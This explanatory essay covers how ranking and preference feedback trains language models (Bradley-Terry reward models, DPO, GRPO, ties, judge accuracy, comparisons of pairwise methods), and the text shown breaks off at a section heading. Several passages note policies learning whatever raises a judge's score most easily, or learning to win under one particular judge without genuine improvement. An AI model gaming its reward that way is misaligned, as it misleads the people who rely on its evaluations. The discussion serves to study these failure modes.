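# When ranking feedback can train a model, and whether this can be checked in advance

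## How rankings train a model, and what a task must supply

Ranking feedback is a training signal that records which of two or more answers to the same prompt is better, but not how good each one is. Developers of large language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) rely on it for qualities that nobody knows how to express as a formula, such as helpfulness, tact or a readable style. The main alternative is a pointwise score, a number that a judge gives to one answer on its own, such as seven out of ten.

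A model receives a prompt and produces several answers, which differ because the model picks each next word partly at random. A judge, who may be a person or a second model, compares the answers. An algorithm then adjusts the first model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely and answers like the others less likely. The process repeats with a new prompt. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward.

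Before the method was used on chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. A comparison typically took three to five seconds. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

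It is less clear whether the same approach suits any given task. A judge who has to pick the better answer will pick one even if the answers are equally good, and the algorithm will train on that choice. So a developer would like to know what a task must supply for a ranking of its answers to be meaningful, and whether this can be checked before paying for a training run. Much of this depends on how the algorithms use a ranking.

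### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

One way to use comparisons is to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a number, and then to train the policy to raise that number. The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward $r$, and that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their rewards:

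$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, it has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is higher by 3, a 95% chance. Christiano and colleagues note that the difference between two players' chess ratings similarly predicts how often one beats the other.

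Training runs this backwards. The developer has the choices and looks for the rewards that would have made them most probable, which means minimising, over all comparisons of a winner $w$ with a loser $l$, the average of

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

This loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the winner 2 higher than the loser, 0.69 if it scores them equally, and 2.13 if it scores the loser 2 higher than the winner.

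The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted choice. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw reward as an absolute measure of quality. A reward of 4.2 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the reward of another answer to the same prompt. The gap between the two reflects how reliably judges pick one answer over the other. Judges can be very reliable about a trivial difference that is easy to spot, so a large gap doesn't necessarily mean that one answer is much better.

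*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that when judges label a pair only once, the loss keeps falling however wide the gap between the two rewards becomes, so training always pushes them further apart. Opposing verdicts on the same pair limit the gap. If half the judges prefer A and half prefer B, the loss is lowest when the rewards are equal, and the model correctly treats the answers as tied.

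The best-known use of this method is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which OpenAI described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. These comparisons overlap heavily, and when OpenAI shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned its training examples too closely and did worse on new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single update prevented this. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that averaging over those pairs also stops prompts with many answers from dominating the training.

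The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The reward models predicted these contractors' choices with 72.4% accuracy, and the choices of contractors whose data they had not been trained on with 69.6% accuracy. The models therefore predicted a contractor's choices about as well as another contractor would have.

The policy then trains against the reward model. Its objective has two parts:

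$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ an answer that the policy $\pi$ produces, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from that copy, and $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. The penalty matters because the reward model was trained only on comparisons of a certain kind of answer, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from them. Trained this way, the largest InstructGPT model beat the original GPT-3 in 85% of direct comparisons.

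### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO for short, starts from the objective above and asks what the ideal policy would look like for a given reward. The answer has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

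The ideal policy takes the old model's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to the reward. $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because that would mean summing over every possible answer. But the equation can be turned around to give the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

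Now put this into the Bradley-Terry model. Two answers to the same prompt share the same $Z(x)$, and since only the difference of rewards counts, the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing but the policy, the frozen copy and the comparisons:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

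Each training step makes the winner more probable and the loser less so. The step is larger when the policy ranks the pair in the wrong order and shrinks as the policy learns the right order. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable in training than the older pipeline.

At the start of training, the policy and the frozen copy are identical, so both logarithms in the formula are zero for every pair, and every pair carries the same weight. A comparison between a superb answer and a useless one counts as much as a comparison between two answers that a judge could barely tell apart. The weights diverge later depending on how well the policy has already learned each verdict, but how much better the winner was never affects them.

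### Group-relative training, with ranks as rewards

The algorithm behind InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), needs a baseline: an estimate of how well the policy can expect to do on a prompt, so that an answer earns credit for beating that expectation and none for belonging to an easy prompt. PPO gets the baseline from another network, usually about as big as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper substitute under the name of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy answers the same question several times, 64 times in DeepSeek's own runs, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. Each answer $i$ in a group of $G$ then has an advantage:

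$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Every token of the answer (a word or a piece of one) carries that same advantage. For each token the algorithm then raises

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the token's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. A positive advantage pushes $\rho$ up and a negative one pushes it down, and the clip removes the incentive to go further once the probability has moved by more than the fraction $\varepsilon$ in one round. A KL term holds the policy near its frozen copy, as before. DeepSeek's model went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, after this stage.

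GRPO does not care where the rewards come from. They can come from a verifier, meaning a program or a reference answer that settles whether an answer is correct without anyone's opinion. They can come from a reward model. Or they can be ranks. Niu and colleagues trained a model that reads four answers side by side and outputs their order, and in the version of their method for tasks without a verifier they turn the ranks into evenly spaced rewards:

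$$r_i = \frac{G - \mathrm{rank}_i}{G - 1}$$

Their reason is that a reward model's scores have no upper limit, whereas ranks always lie between 0 and 1. One extremely high score raises the group's average and makes the ordinary answers look alike.

For four answers, the formula gives values of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a population standard deviation (the root of the average squared distance from the mean) of 0.373. Subtracting the mean from each value and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training therefore pushes the best answer up as strongly as it pushes the worst one down, and pushes the middle two less.

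Some implementations leave out the division. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides by the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) skips the calculation and spaces the advantages evenly between 2 and −2. These choices give the following advantages for the same four ranks.

| Treatment of four ranked answers | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
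|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtracted, no division | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.17 | −0.50 |
| Divided by the population standard deviation | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Divided by the sample standard deviation, as in Shen and colleagues | 1.16 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −1.16 |
| Fixed spacing, as in Choi and colleagues | 2.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −2.00 |

### Ranking answers that are equally good

None of these numbers depends on how much the answers differ in quality. If a judge ranks four essays, the advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether one essay is brilliant and another unreadable or all four differ only by a comma. Forcing a judge to rank equally good answers therefore produces a full-sized training signal made up of noise.

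Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about the size of the gaps between scores, much as ranking does. Scores of 9, 6, 3 and 0 lead to the advantages above, and so do scores of 7.03, 7.02, 7.01 and 7.00. Without the division, the top answer gets an advantage of 4.5 in the first case and 0.015 in the second. Leaving out the division doesn't help with ranks, where the top answer gets 0.5 in both cases, because the judge's list gives only the order of the answers.

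How much harm this does depends on how the judge breaks the tie. If the judge effectively picks at random, each answer's advantage averages to zero over many picks, so the pushes mostly cancel in the long run, though they still make each step less accurate. If the judge breaks ties by some habit, such as picking the longer answer, the pushes add up and the policy learns to write longer answers.

Choi and colleagues intend the amplification. Their method is meant to boost "even small but reliable ordinal differences" to a fixed size. Their reason is that reward models are better at ranking answers than at measuring the gaps between them. This seems fair if the differences are reliable, but if they aren't, the method boosts noise just as much. They calculate that the fixed spacing multiplies the expected squared size of the random part of each update by $4(G+1)/3(G-1)$ relative to ordinary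 GRPO, which is 2.2 for groups of four and 1.7 for the groups of eight in their experiments.

On mathematics problems, Niu and colleagues ranked correct answers above incorrect ones but randomly shuffled the order within each class. Ordinary GRPO averaged 36.3% over four benchmarks, the shuffled ranking 37.5%, and the ranking from their trained model 38.0%. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on information about which correct answer was better, and on one benchmark the shuffled order scored highest. Random rankings may still do harm on tasks without a verifier, because those tasks lack a safeguard that the method uses here. The safeguard limits the penalty on correct answers to a tiny amount, so even a meaningless order among them mainly makes correct answers more likely.

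The obvious remedy is to let the judge declare a tie. Christiano and colleagues let their contractors mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. They recorded an "equally good" pair as half a vote for each clip, which pulls the two rewards together, and dropped the pairs marked impossible to compare. They found ties useful to the reward model so long as they were not too common. The original form of DPO cannot use ties because every pair needs a winner and a loser. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) addresses this limitation.

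For group-relative training, Shen and colleagues have the judge compare every pair of answers under each item of a rubric, a written list of criteria, and count a tie as half a win. The same counting rule can be applied to a single overall verdict per pair, with each answer's share of wins as its reward. Four answers in strict order still get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, as before, but verdicts that don't put the answers in strict order now give different rewards.

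| Verdicts on four answers | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict order | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| One clear winner, the rest tied | 1, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Best and worst clear, middle two tied | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| All tied | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| All tied except for one stray verdict | 0.67, 0.5, 0.5, 0.33 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

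When all the answers tie, the policy correctly stays unchanged. (The standard deviation is then zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) In the last row, five of the six comparisons were ties and the judge made a mistake on the other. The advantages still match those of a group with a real best and a real worst answer, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even a small spread. Without the division, the mistake would produce advantages of only 0.17 and −0.17, compared with 0.5 and −0.5 for the real difference. Ties therefore help most when the judge uses them consistently and the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

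### When a task is rankable

The algorithms accept any order, so something else has to make the order meaningful. We call a task rankable, for a given judge and policy, when all of the following conditions hold.

- A settled order exists. The evaluator's preferences among the answers stay the same on a second asking and do not run in a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Someone who picks the seaside over the mountains on Monday and the mountains over the seaside on Thursday has no settled order of holidays.
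- The judge can see it. The difference that matters has to show in the answers, to this judge, with the time and tools at hand. A diner cannot tell from two plates of food which kitchen washes its knives.
- The policy's answers differ in it. At least some prompts must yield an informative pair, that is, two answers that differ in the quality the training is meant to improve. A teacher who collects thirty copies of the same essay has nothing to rank.
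- Order alone is enough for the goal. Ordinal information (which is better) has to do the job without cardinal information (by how much). A town that ranks three bridge designs by strength still does not know whether the strongest one will carry a lorry.

Each failure affects training differently. The Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a perfect cycle among three answers, because no three numbers can each be larger than the next in a circle. Its best fit gives all three answers the same reward, as it would if the judge had no preference. A judge who cannot see the quality in question will usually rank by something else. Identical answers produce either no signal or, if the judge is forced to rank them, the noise described above. When the goal depends on magnitudes, training can run smoothly and still optimize the wrong objective.

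Rankability depends on the judge and the policy as well as the task. A mathematician may well be able to rank two long proofs that a schoolchild cannot, because the child cannot see which one has the gap. The policy matters just as much, and it changes during training. In GRPO with a verifier that only marks answers right or wrong, a group that is all right or all wrong has no spread in reward and provides no training signal, which is why *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) filters such groups out. Niu and colleagues tracked the share of prompts with mixed results. On problems of medium difficulty, it fell from about 60% at the start of training to about 40% near the end, as the policy came to solve more of them every time. On hard problems, the share stayed roughly flat, because some prompts the policy had always failed became mixed while others came to be solved every time. The problems and the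 verifier stayed the same throughout, so only the policy can account for the change.

The judge can also become outdated as the policy changes. *DeepSeekMath* notes that an old reward model may no longer be good enough for the policy it helped train, and describes retraining it on the policy's newer answers, mixed with 10% older data. DPO has a similar problem when it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, because an earlier model wrote the answers being compared, and they may show mistakes that the current policy no longer makes.

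Rankability differs from verifiability. Choi and colleagues call a setting verifiable when each prompt has a well-defined correct answer, but the judge may not have access to that answer. The product of two ten-digit numbers is easy to check with a calculator, yet a judge without one who sees two confident, neatly laid out results can only guess. A task can also be rankable without being verifiable. No program can prove that one apology is more gracious than another, but most readers could rank a sincere apology above a sarcastic one, and a policy could learn from their rankings. Even a perfect verifier only places correct answers above incorrect ones and can't determine which of two correct answers is better.

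Agreement between judges does not prove that their rankings reflect the quality a model is meant to learn. Ten people at a wine tasting may all prefer the wine from the heavier bottle. Their verdicts would be consistent and a reward model would fit them well, but they would reflect the bottle rather than the wine. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that testing a model with the same people who trained it shows that the model has fitted their judgements, not that "those human evaluations capture what we really care about". Low agreement does not prove that a task is unrankable, either. Two editors may each have a firm and visible order of preference and still disagree about nearly everything. The task is rankable with either editor as the judge, but not if someone pools their verdicts and treats them as one person's.

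## Tasks with clear quality differences

Comparison training's early successes came on tasks where people could easily see which attempt was better. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 experiments, for example, anyone could tell whether a simulated robot had completed a backflip or fallen on its back. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) applied the method to written summaries, and OpenAI extended it to general instructions with InstructGPT in 2022.

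People made those judgements. In much of the recent work on open-ended tasks, the judge is another language model, usually given a rubric, and it will give each answer a mark out of ten if asked. Marking also takes fewer judgements. Eight answers need eight marks, but 28 comparisons if the judge looks at every pair. Comparing therefore has to be better than marking by enough to justify the extra judgements.

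### Scores that drift, bunch and tie

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with having a judge score long answers one at a time. First, the standard drifts, so a seven may mean a different quality on another prompt or later in training. Second, scores cluster because many answers to the same prompt do about equally well on the easy criteria. Training makes the clustering worse, because the policy learns whatever raises its score most easily, such as a tidy style, until every answer gets full marks for it.

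Scores that bunch together are a more serious problem than scores that drift between prompts. GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, which limits the effect of drift, but a group of answers with equal scores gives the policy no training signal.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, measured how severely scores can bunch together. They trained a language model to reason in writing about a single answer and then give a verdict, and they used the probability of a favourable verdict as the answer's score. Of these scores, 42.3% fell below 0.1 and 46.0% above 0.9, leaving 11.7% in between. They think the written reasoning has usually determined the verdict before the model gives it, so the verdict is nearly certain. Two good answers therefore both score close to 1, even if one is clearly better.

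Yang and colleagues saw the effect on training when they taught Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, to write research reports using web search. The untrained model scored 32.1 on a benchmark of such reports. When the reward was one overall mark per report, the score rose to 38.6 after one pass through the training data and fell back to 32.1 after the second. When the reward was each report's share of wins against the others, the score rose to 46.3 and then 50.6.

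But one pointwise scoring method, GDPO, reached 50.7 after the second pass, slightly more than the win rates did. GDPO scores each criterion separately and puts the scores on a common scale before adding them, so some of the trouble with scoring may come from reducing everything to one number.

### Scoring, ranking and comparing the same items

Training runs don't isolate the judge's accuracy, because a good result can also come from the algorithm or from luck. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) measured accuracy directly in a test without training. The test was pre-registered, meaning that Yu wrote down the analysis and predictions before running it.

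The items came from a simulated lunar lander, a standard task in which a program lands a small craft on a pad. Yu took 279 moments from five stages of a policy's training. Each moment had several attempts in progress, and Yu produced a text description of how each attempt continued. This gave 2,046 descriptions and 6,792 pairs. Two judges, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, evaluated the descriptions in three formats. They scored each description from 0 to 10, ranked all the descriptions from one moment with ties allowed, and compared two descriptions directly. The simulator's reward determined the correct order. A tie counted as half right, so guessing would score 50%.

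| Judge | Scoring each | Ranking the group | Comparing two | Pairs with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 57.1% | 64.3% | 65.2% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 55.3% | 65.7% | 66.0% | 50% |

Ranking beat scoring by 7.2 points with the weaker judge (95% interval 5.5 to 9.0) and by 10.5 points with the stronger one (8.5 to 12.5). Direct comparison did about as well as ranking, though Yu tried it on only 823 of the pairs. Ranking also needs only one request to order a whole group.

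Yu had predicted that the stronger judge, Flash, would narrow the gap, but Flash widened it because its marks went to extremes. It gave 274 of the descriptions a zero and 731 a nine. When it ranked the same descriptions, only 2.7% of pairs tied.

Ties explain only part of the difference. If half the pairs tie and each tie counts as half right, an overall accuracy of 55.3% means Flash was right about 61% of the time when its marks differed, which is still below the 66% it achieved by ranking.

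An accuracy of 66% is low, and Yu attributes much of the shortfall to the answer key. Both judges ranked pairs correctly almost every time when one lander had crashed and the other had not. They agreed with the simulator only 62% to 66% of the time when one lander had come to rest and the other had run out of time. In 76% of those time-outs, the lander was already standing motionless on both legs. The simulator withheld the landing bonus only because the engines were still firing slightly, and the judges' instructions did not require the engines to be off. The judges could therefore reasonably call such a pair equal or prefer the time-out.

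This makes the absolute figures hard to interpret, but the comparison between formats still holds because all three were scored against the same answer key. I'd be more cautious about applying the result to essays, where the size of the advantage may be quite different, because the items were short factual descriptions of physical events.

### Accuracy and the size of the gap

Yu also sorted the pairs by the actual gap between the two outcomes. For near ties, every format's accuracy was close to chance. For clear differences, ranking and comparing were 10 to 15 points more accurate than scoring.

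Errors near ties do less damage than one might expect. Suppose a verdict counts as +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and the judge errs with probability $q$. The average verdict is then

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q \cdot (-1) = 1 - 2q$$

A judge who gets a random quarter of all pairs wrong supplies half the signal on every pair, even when the difference is obvious. If the same number of mistakes fell only on nearly equal pairs, the judge would supply almost the full signal on the clear ones.

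Yu tested this by corrupting about 25% of the labels in different ways while training a lander. The final return, the simulator's measure of success, was 262 with clean labels. It was 258 when the errors fell on nearly tied pairs, and 250 when they favoured whichever attempt came first. Errors spread evenly over all pairs cut it to 70, with wide variation between runs. A version of the method that also learned to predict verdicts from the lander's position still reached 259 with these evenly spread errors.

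This reassurance applies only to errors that depend on the size of the quality gap or the order in which the answers are presented. It does not cover other biases, such as favouring the longer answer.

It also assumes that the policy produces enough clear pairs. In another experiment, Yu added a requirement that the craft finish on the left half of the pad, which the simulator's reward ignores, and Flash-Lite ranked the attempts. Before training, Flash-Lite had picked the left-hand landing in 98% of left-against-right pairs, but the craft crashed in every episode of all five training runs.

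An untrained lander almost always crashes, so nearly every early comparison was between two crashes. The descriptions left out the craft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, so the judge couldn't tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact. After Yu added these details, accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on clearly different crashes but stayed at 53% on nearly equal ones.

All five new runs learned the requirement, and 99% of the attempts that didn't crash finished on the left, against 52% under the ordinary reward. But only 27% of attempts landed, compared with 92% when the simulator supplied perfect comparisons. Yu attributes the gap to the judge's poor accuracy in comparing nearly equal failures, which make up most of the pairs early in training.

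### Judging one criterion at a time

A landing can be good or bad in only a few ways, but an essay can do well on one criterion and badly on another, for example by being accurate but dull. *MatrixReward*, the method of Shen and colleagues, has the judge assess one criterion at a time and then combines the judgments.

They give a worked example. A user asks for a poem about a girl who doesn't give the speaker butterflies, because butterflies leave and his feelings for her will stay. The policy writes eight poems, which make 28 pairs. The judge compares every pair under each of four criteria, so the group takes 112 requests. For each poem and criterion, the method records the share of comparisons won, counting a tie as half a win. The result is a matrix with one row per poem and one column per criterion. Four of the eight rows look like this:

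| Poem | Is an original poem | Makes the requested contrast | Poetic craft | Sincere tone | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The method then decides how much each criterion should count. It rescales each column to run from 0 to 1 and computes

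$$d_k = \sigma_k \sum_{\ell \neq k} (1 - \rho_{k\ell})$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of column $k$ and $\rho_{k\ell}$ its correlation with column $\ell$. A criterion gains weight if it separates the poems well and loses weight if it merely repeats another criterion. The method blends these weights with fixed ones that a language model assigned when it wrote the rubric. For the butterfly poems, the fixed weights made up 84% of the blend.

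The last step turns each row into a single reward. The method scales each original column to a common length, multiplies it by its weight, and notes the best and worst values that any of the eight poems achieved on it. The best values together describe an imaginary ideal poem and the worst ones an imaginary dud. A poem's reward depends on its straight-line distance to each:

$$r_i = \frac{D_i^-}{D_i^+ + D_i^-}$$

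Here $D_i^+$ is the distance to the ideal and $D_i^-$ the distance to the dud. Poem 8 is 0.013 from the ideal and 0.232 from the dud, so its reward is 0.95. Every correctly formatted poem then gets the same bonus, which changes nothing here, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages as usual.

Shen and colleagues prefer distances to a weighted average because an average lets a strength on one criterion cancel a weakness on another. Averaging the win rates with the same weights puts poem 7 slightly ahead of poem 1, at 0.39 against 0.38. The distance formula puts poem 1 ahead, because squaring makes one large lead count for more than several small ones, and poem 1 does well on the requested contrast. Either order seems defensible given the judge's verdicts, so the ranking of these two poems depends on the choice of formula.

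Shen and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B, a newer Qwen model, and averaged the scores over four benchmarks of open-ended requests. *MatrixReward* scored 63.02. The best of the other pairwise methods scored 61.79, and the best pointwise baseline, a refinement of GRPO called DAPO, scored 56.09.

To find out how much of this gain came from comparing, they filled the same matrix with pointwise scores and left the rest of the method unchanged. The average fell to 57.86, so comparing added about five points, and the weights and distances added a little under two points to the best pointwise baseline.

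Separating the criteria did not improve the score by itself. When Shen and colleagues replaced the distance formula with a weighted average of the win rates, the score was 59.83, lower than the 61.79 of the rival method, which uses one overall verdict per pair. A variant that covers all the criteria in a single request per pair scored 62.23 and used 74% fewer tokens. The full method used 2.00 billion tokens for judging, compared with 0.07 billion for DAPO.

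The experiment also included a version of Choi and colleagues' method, which scores answers one at a time and keeps only the order of the scores. It reached 53.53, below the 54.77 of ordinary GRPO with a single overall mark per answer. Ranking answers by their separate marks apparently doesn't bring the benefit of comparing them directly, presumably because errors in the marks carry over into the ranks. The method may do better with the trained reward models that Choi and colleagues intended it for.

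### When the training judge also sets the exam

In Shen and colleagues' experiments, the same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, judged answers during training and on all four benchmarks. If it favours confident openings, training will instil them and the benchmarks will score them highly. The scores therefore show that the policy learned to produce answers this judge prefers, but not whether people, or even a different model, would prefer them. Shen and colleagues also report no repeat runs, so a one-point difference between two pairwise methods could be chance.

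*MatrixReward* beat DAPO by 17.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.8 on Arena-Hard v2, which both compare each answer with a rival answer. It led by only 0.8 on WildBench, whose standard procedure scores answers individually. Individual scores may be too coarse to show the improvement, which would fit the evidence that scores bunch together. Or the policy may have learned what wins head-to-head comparisons under this particular judge, without its answers otherwise getting much better.

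Wang and colleagues' experiments help here because the models that judged the answers were not the ones that supplied the rewards. They trained policies with their own reward models, built on Meta's Llama, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 to assess the answers on the open-ended benchmarks. They started by comparing two reward models they had trained on the same human preferences. One outputs a number, and the other reasons in writing about two answers and names the better one. The second was much better at picking the preferred answer but, puzzlingly, hardly any better as a source of rewards.

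Wang and colleagues blame the usual way of turning a comparison model's verdicts into rewards, which is to take the probability that an answer beats one reference answer. They instead compared all eight answers with one another and rewarded each by its number of wins. On AlpacaEval 2, the policy trained with the reward model that gives each answer a number scored 33.2, compared with 35.8 for the one trained on probabilities and 38.7 for the one trained on win counts. On WildBench, win counts raised the score from 48.3 to 56.6. The advantage of comparing answers can therefore persist under a different judge, and it can appear when answers are marked individually as well as when they are compared head to head.

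The method's headline result of 41.3 on AlpacaEval 2 comes from a variant that also takes a majority vote over eight verdicts per comparison. But extra computation does not explain the basic gain. In a test with smaller reward models and equal numbers of queries, win counts scored 36.4, compared with 32.8 for the best probability-based reward.

This training did not improve the policy's score on MMLU-Redux, which tests factual knowledge. A model learns few new facts by learning which of its own answers reads better. The policy scored 55.4 before the training and 55.1 after it, and reached 57.3 only with majority voting.

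### Cheaper comparisons and their limits

Comparing every pair of answers takes much more work as the group grows, since 8 answers make 28 pairs but 16 make 120. Wang and colleagues instead compare each new answer with a fixed set of older ones, called anchors, and count how many it beats. This saves work only if there are fewer than about half as many anchors as new answers. Their main experiments used eight of each, which takes 64 comparisons instead of 28.

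Anchors can also record something about how much better one answer is than another. Two similar answers will usually beat the same anchors, while a much better one will beat several more. Wins within a group are less informative when a consistent judge ranks eight answers in strict order, because the counts will be 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 whatever the gaps in quality, although Wang and colleagues say that win counts reflect those gaps. In their tests, a model trained with anchors scored 39.4 on AlpacaEval 2, slightly above one trained with win counts.

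*RankBuffer* (2026) reports a much worse result for fixed anchors. With seven existing answers per prompt as anchors, the method averaged 51.61 on the four benchmarks that Shen and colleagues used, below the 53.06 of GRPO with pointwise scores. A likely reason is that the policy became too good for the anchors. Once all eight new answers beat all seven anchors, every answer has the same count and the policy has nothing to learn from, much as when every answer gets full marks.

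*RankBuffer* addresses this problem with a scale that grows during training. For each prompt, it keeps a list of past answers, called anchors, ordered from worst to best. The judge places each new answer on the list, and if several land in the same gap, it ranks those against one another. An answer better than every anchor becomes the new top of the list. The method also adds an anchor to each crowded gap and eventually removes anchors that no new answer comes near. By the end of training, the policy's own answers made up 82% of the anchors in the highest tenth of the scale.

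This brought the average to 57.27, close to the 57.71 from comparing every pair, with less than half the judging tokens. Skipping the ranking within gaps lowered it to 54.34. Freezing the list after the first pass through the data lowered it to 55.01 when the anchors came from an existing dataset, but raised it from 55.34 to 56.54 when they came from the policy, so the evidence for constant updating is mixed.

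One experiment removed the text of the anchors and left only labels such as A0 and A1. The judge still had to place each answer on the list but had nothing to compare it with. The score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 82.8 to 51.9, well below the 72.7 reached with ordinary pointwise marks.

Yang and colleagues use a knockout tournament to reduce the number of comparisons. The simplest version compares eight answers in pairs, advances the winners to the next round, and gives each answer a point for every win. One tournament takes seven comparisons, but its results are rough because a good answer scores zero if it is paired with the best one in the first round. The method therefore shuffles the answers and repeats the tournament several times.

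Their abstract reports a gain of 4.52 points over the strongest baseline on research reports. That figure is the gap between the best of ten tournament settings and a baseline that compares every pair. GDPO, the pointwise method that treats criteria separately, was a marginally stronger baseline. The ten settings scored between 46.04 and 55.09 and averaged 51.8, about a point above GDPO, but four scored below it. More repeats did not guarantee a higher score either. The best setting, which used eight, was the worst of the ten after the first pass through the data.

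Both *RankBuffer* and Shen and colleagues ran several of these methods on Qwen3-8B, but they used different judges and training prompts, so their average scores can be compared only within a column.

| Source of the reward | Tests by Shen and colleagues | Tests in *RankBuffer* |
|---|---|---|
| One mark per answer, GRPO | 54.77 | 53.06 |
| One mark per answer, DAPO | 56.09 | 53.44 |
| Wins against fixed anchors | not tested | 51.61 |
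| Repeated knockout tournaments | 57.82 | 56.82 |
| A growing list of anchors | not tested | 57.27 |
| Wins over all pairs, one overall verdict | 61.79 | 57.71 |
| Wins over all pairs, one verdict per criterion | 63.02 | not tested |

In both sets of tests, every method that compares answers, except the fixed anchors, beat both pointwise methods. The comparing methods differ only slightly from one another in *RankBuffer* and more in Shen and colleagues' results. The two sets are not fully independent, because *MatrixReward* and *Tournament-GRPO* share several authors, and the code for *RankBuffer* is in the same online account as the code for *Tournament-GRPO*. *RankBuffer* also used the same model as training judge and examiner.

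### What the successful tasks share

In these tasks, the judge can find a crash, a missed instruction or a clumsy line just by reading the description or the text. The answers also differ a good deal in quality. Among the eight butterfly poems, win rates for making the requested contrast ranged from 0 to 0.86. In the *RankBuffer* tests, Qwen3-8B started at 31.1 on AlpacaEval 2, well short of what its judge wanted, so early in training some attempts could be much better than others.

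The researchers also helped make the tasks rankable. For both *MatrixReward* and *RankBuffer*, a language model wrote the criteria for each prompt after reading several existing answers in order of quality, with instructions to look for what made the better ones better. The judge therefore received criteria that had already separated good answers from bad ones on the same prompt. It also received the weights, or a formula applied them afterwards, so the judge didn't have to choose how to weigh a sincere tone against poetic craft.

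## Holistic judgements and unsettled preferences

Many evaluators have to say which answer is better overall without a rubric or fixed weights, so they decide for themselves how much accuracy should count against brevity or tone. This kind of single verdict on several qualities is called a holistic judgement. It may not come from a settled order of preference, because the evaluator's weights can change from one comparison to the next.

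### Three rooms and three criteria

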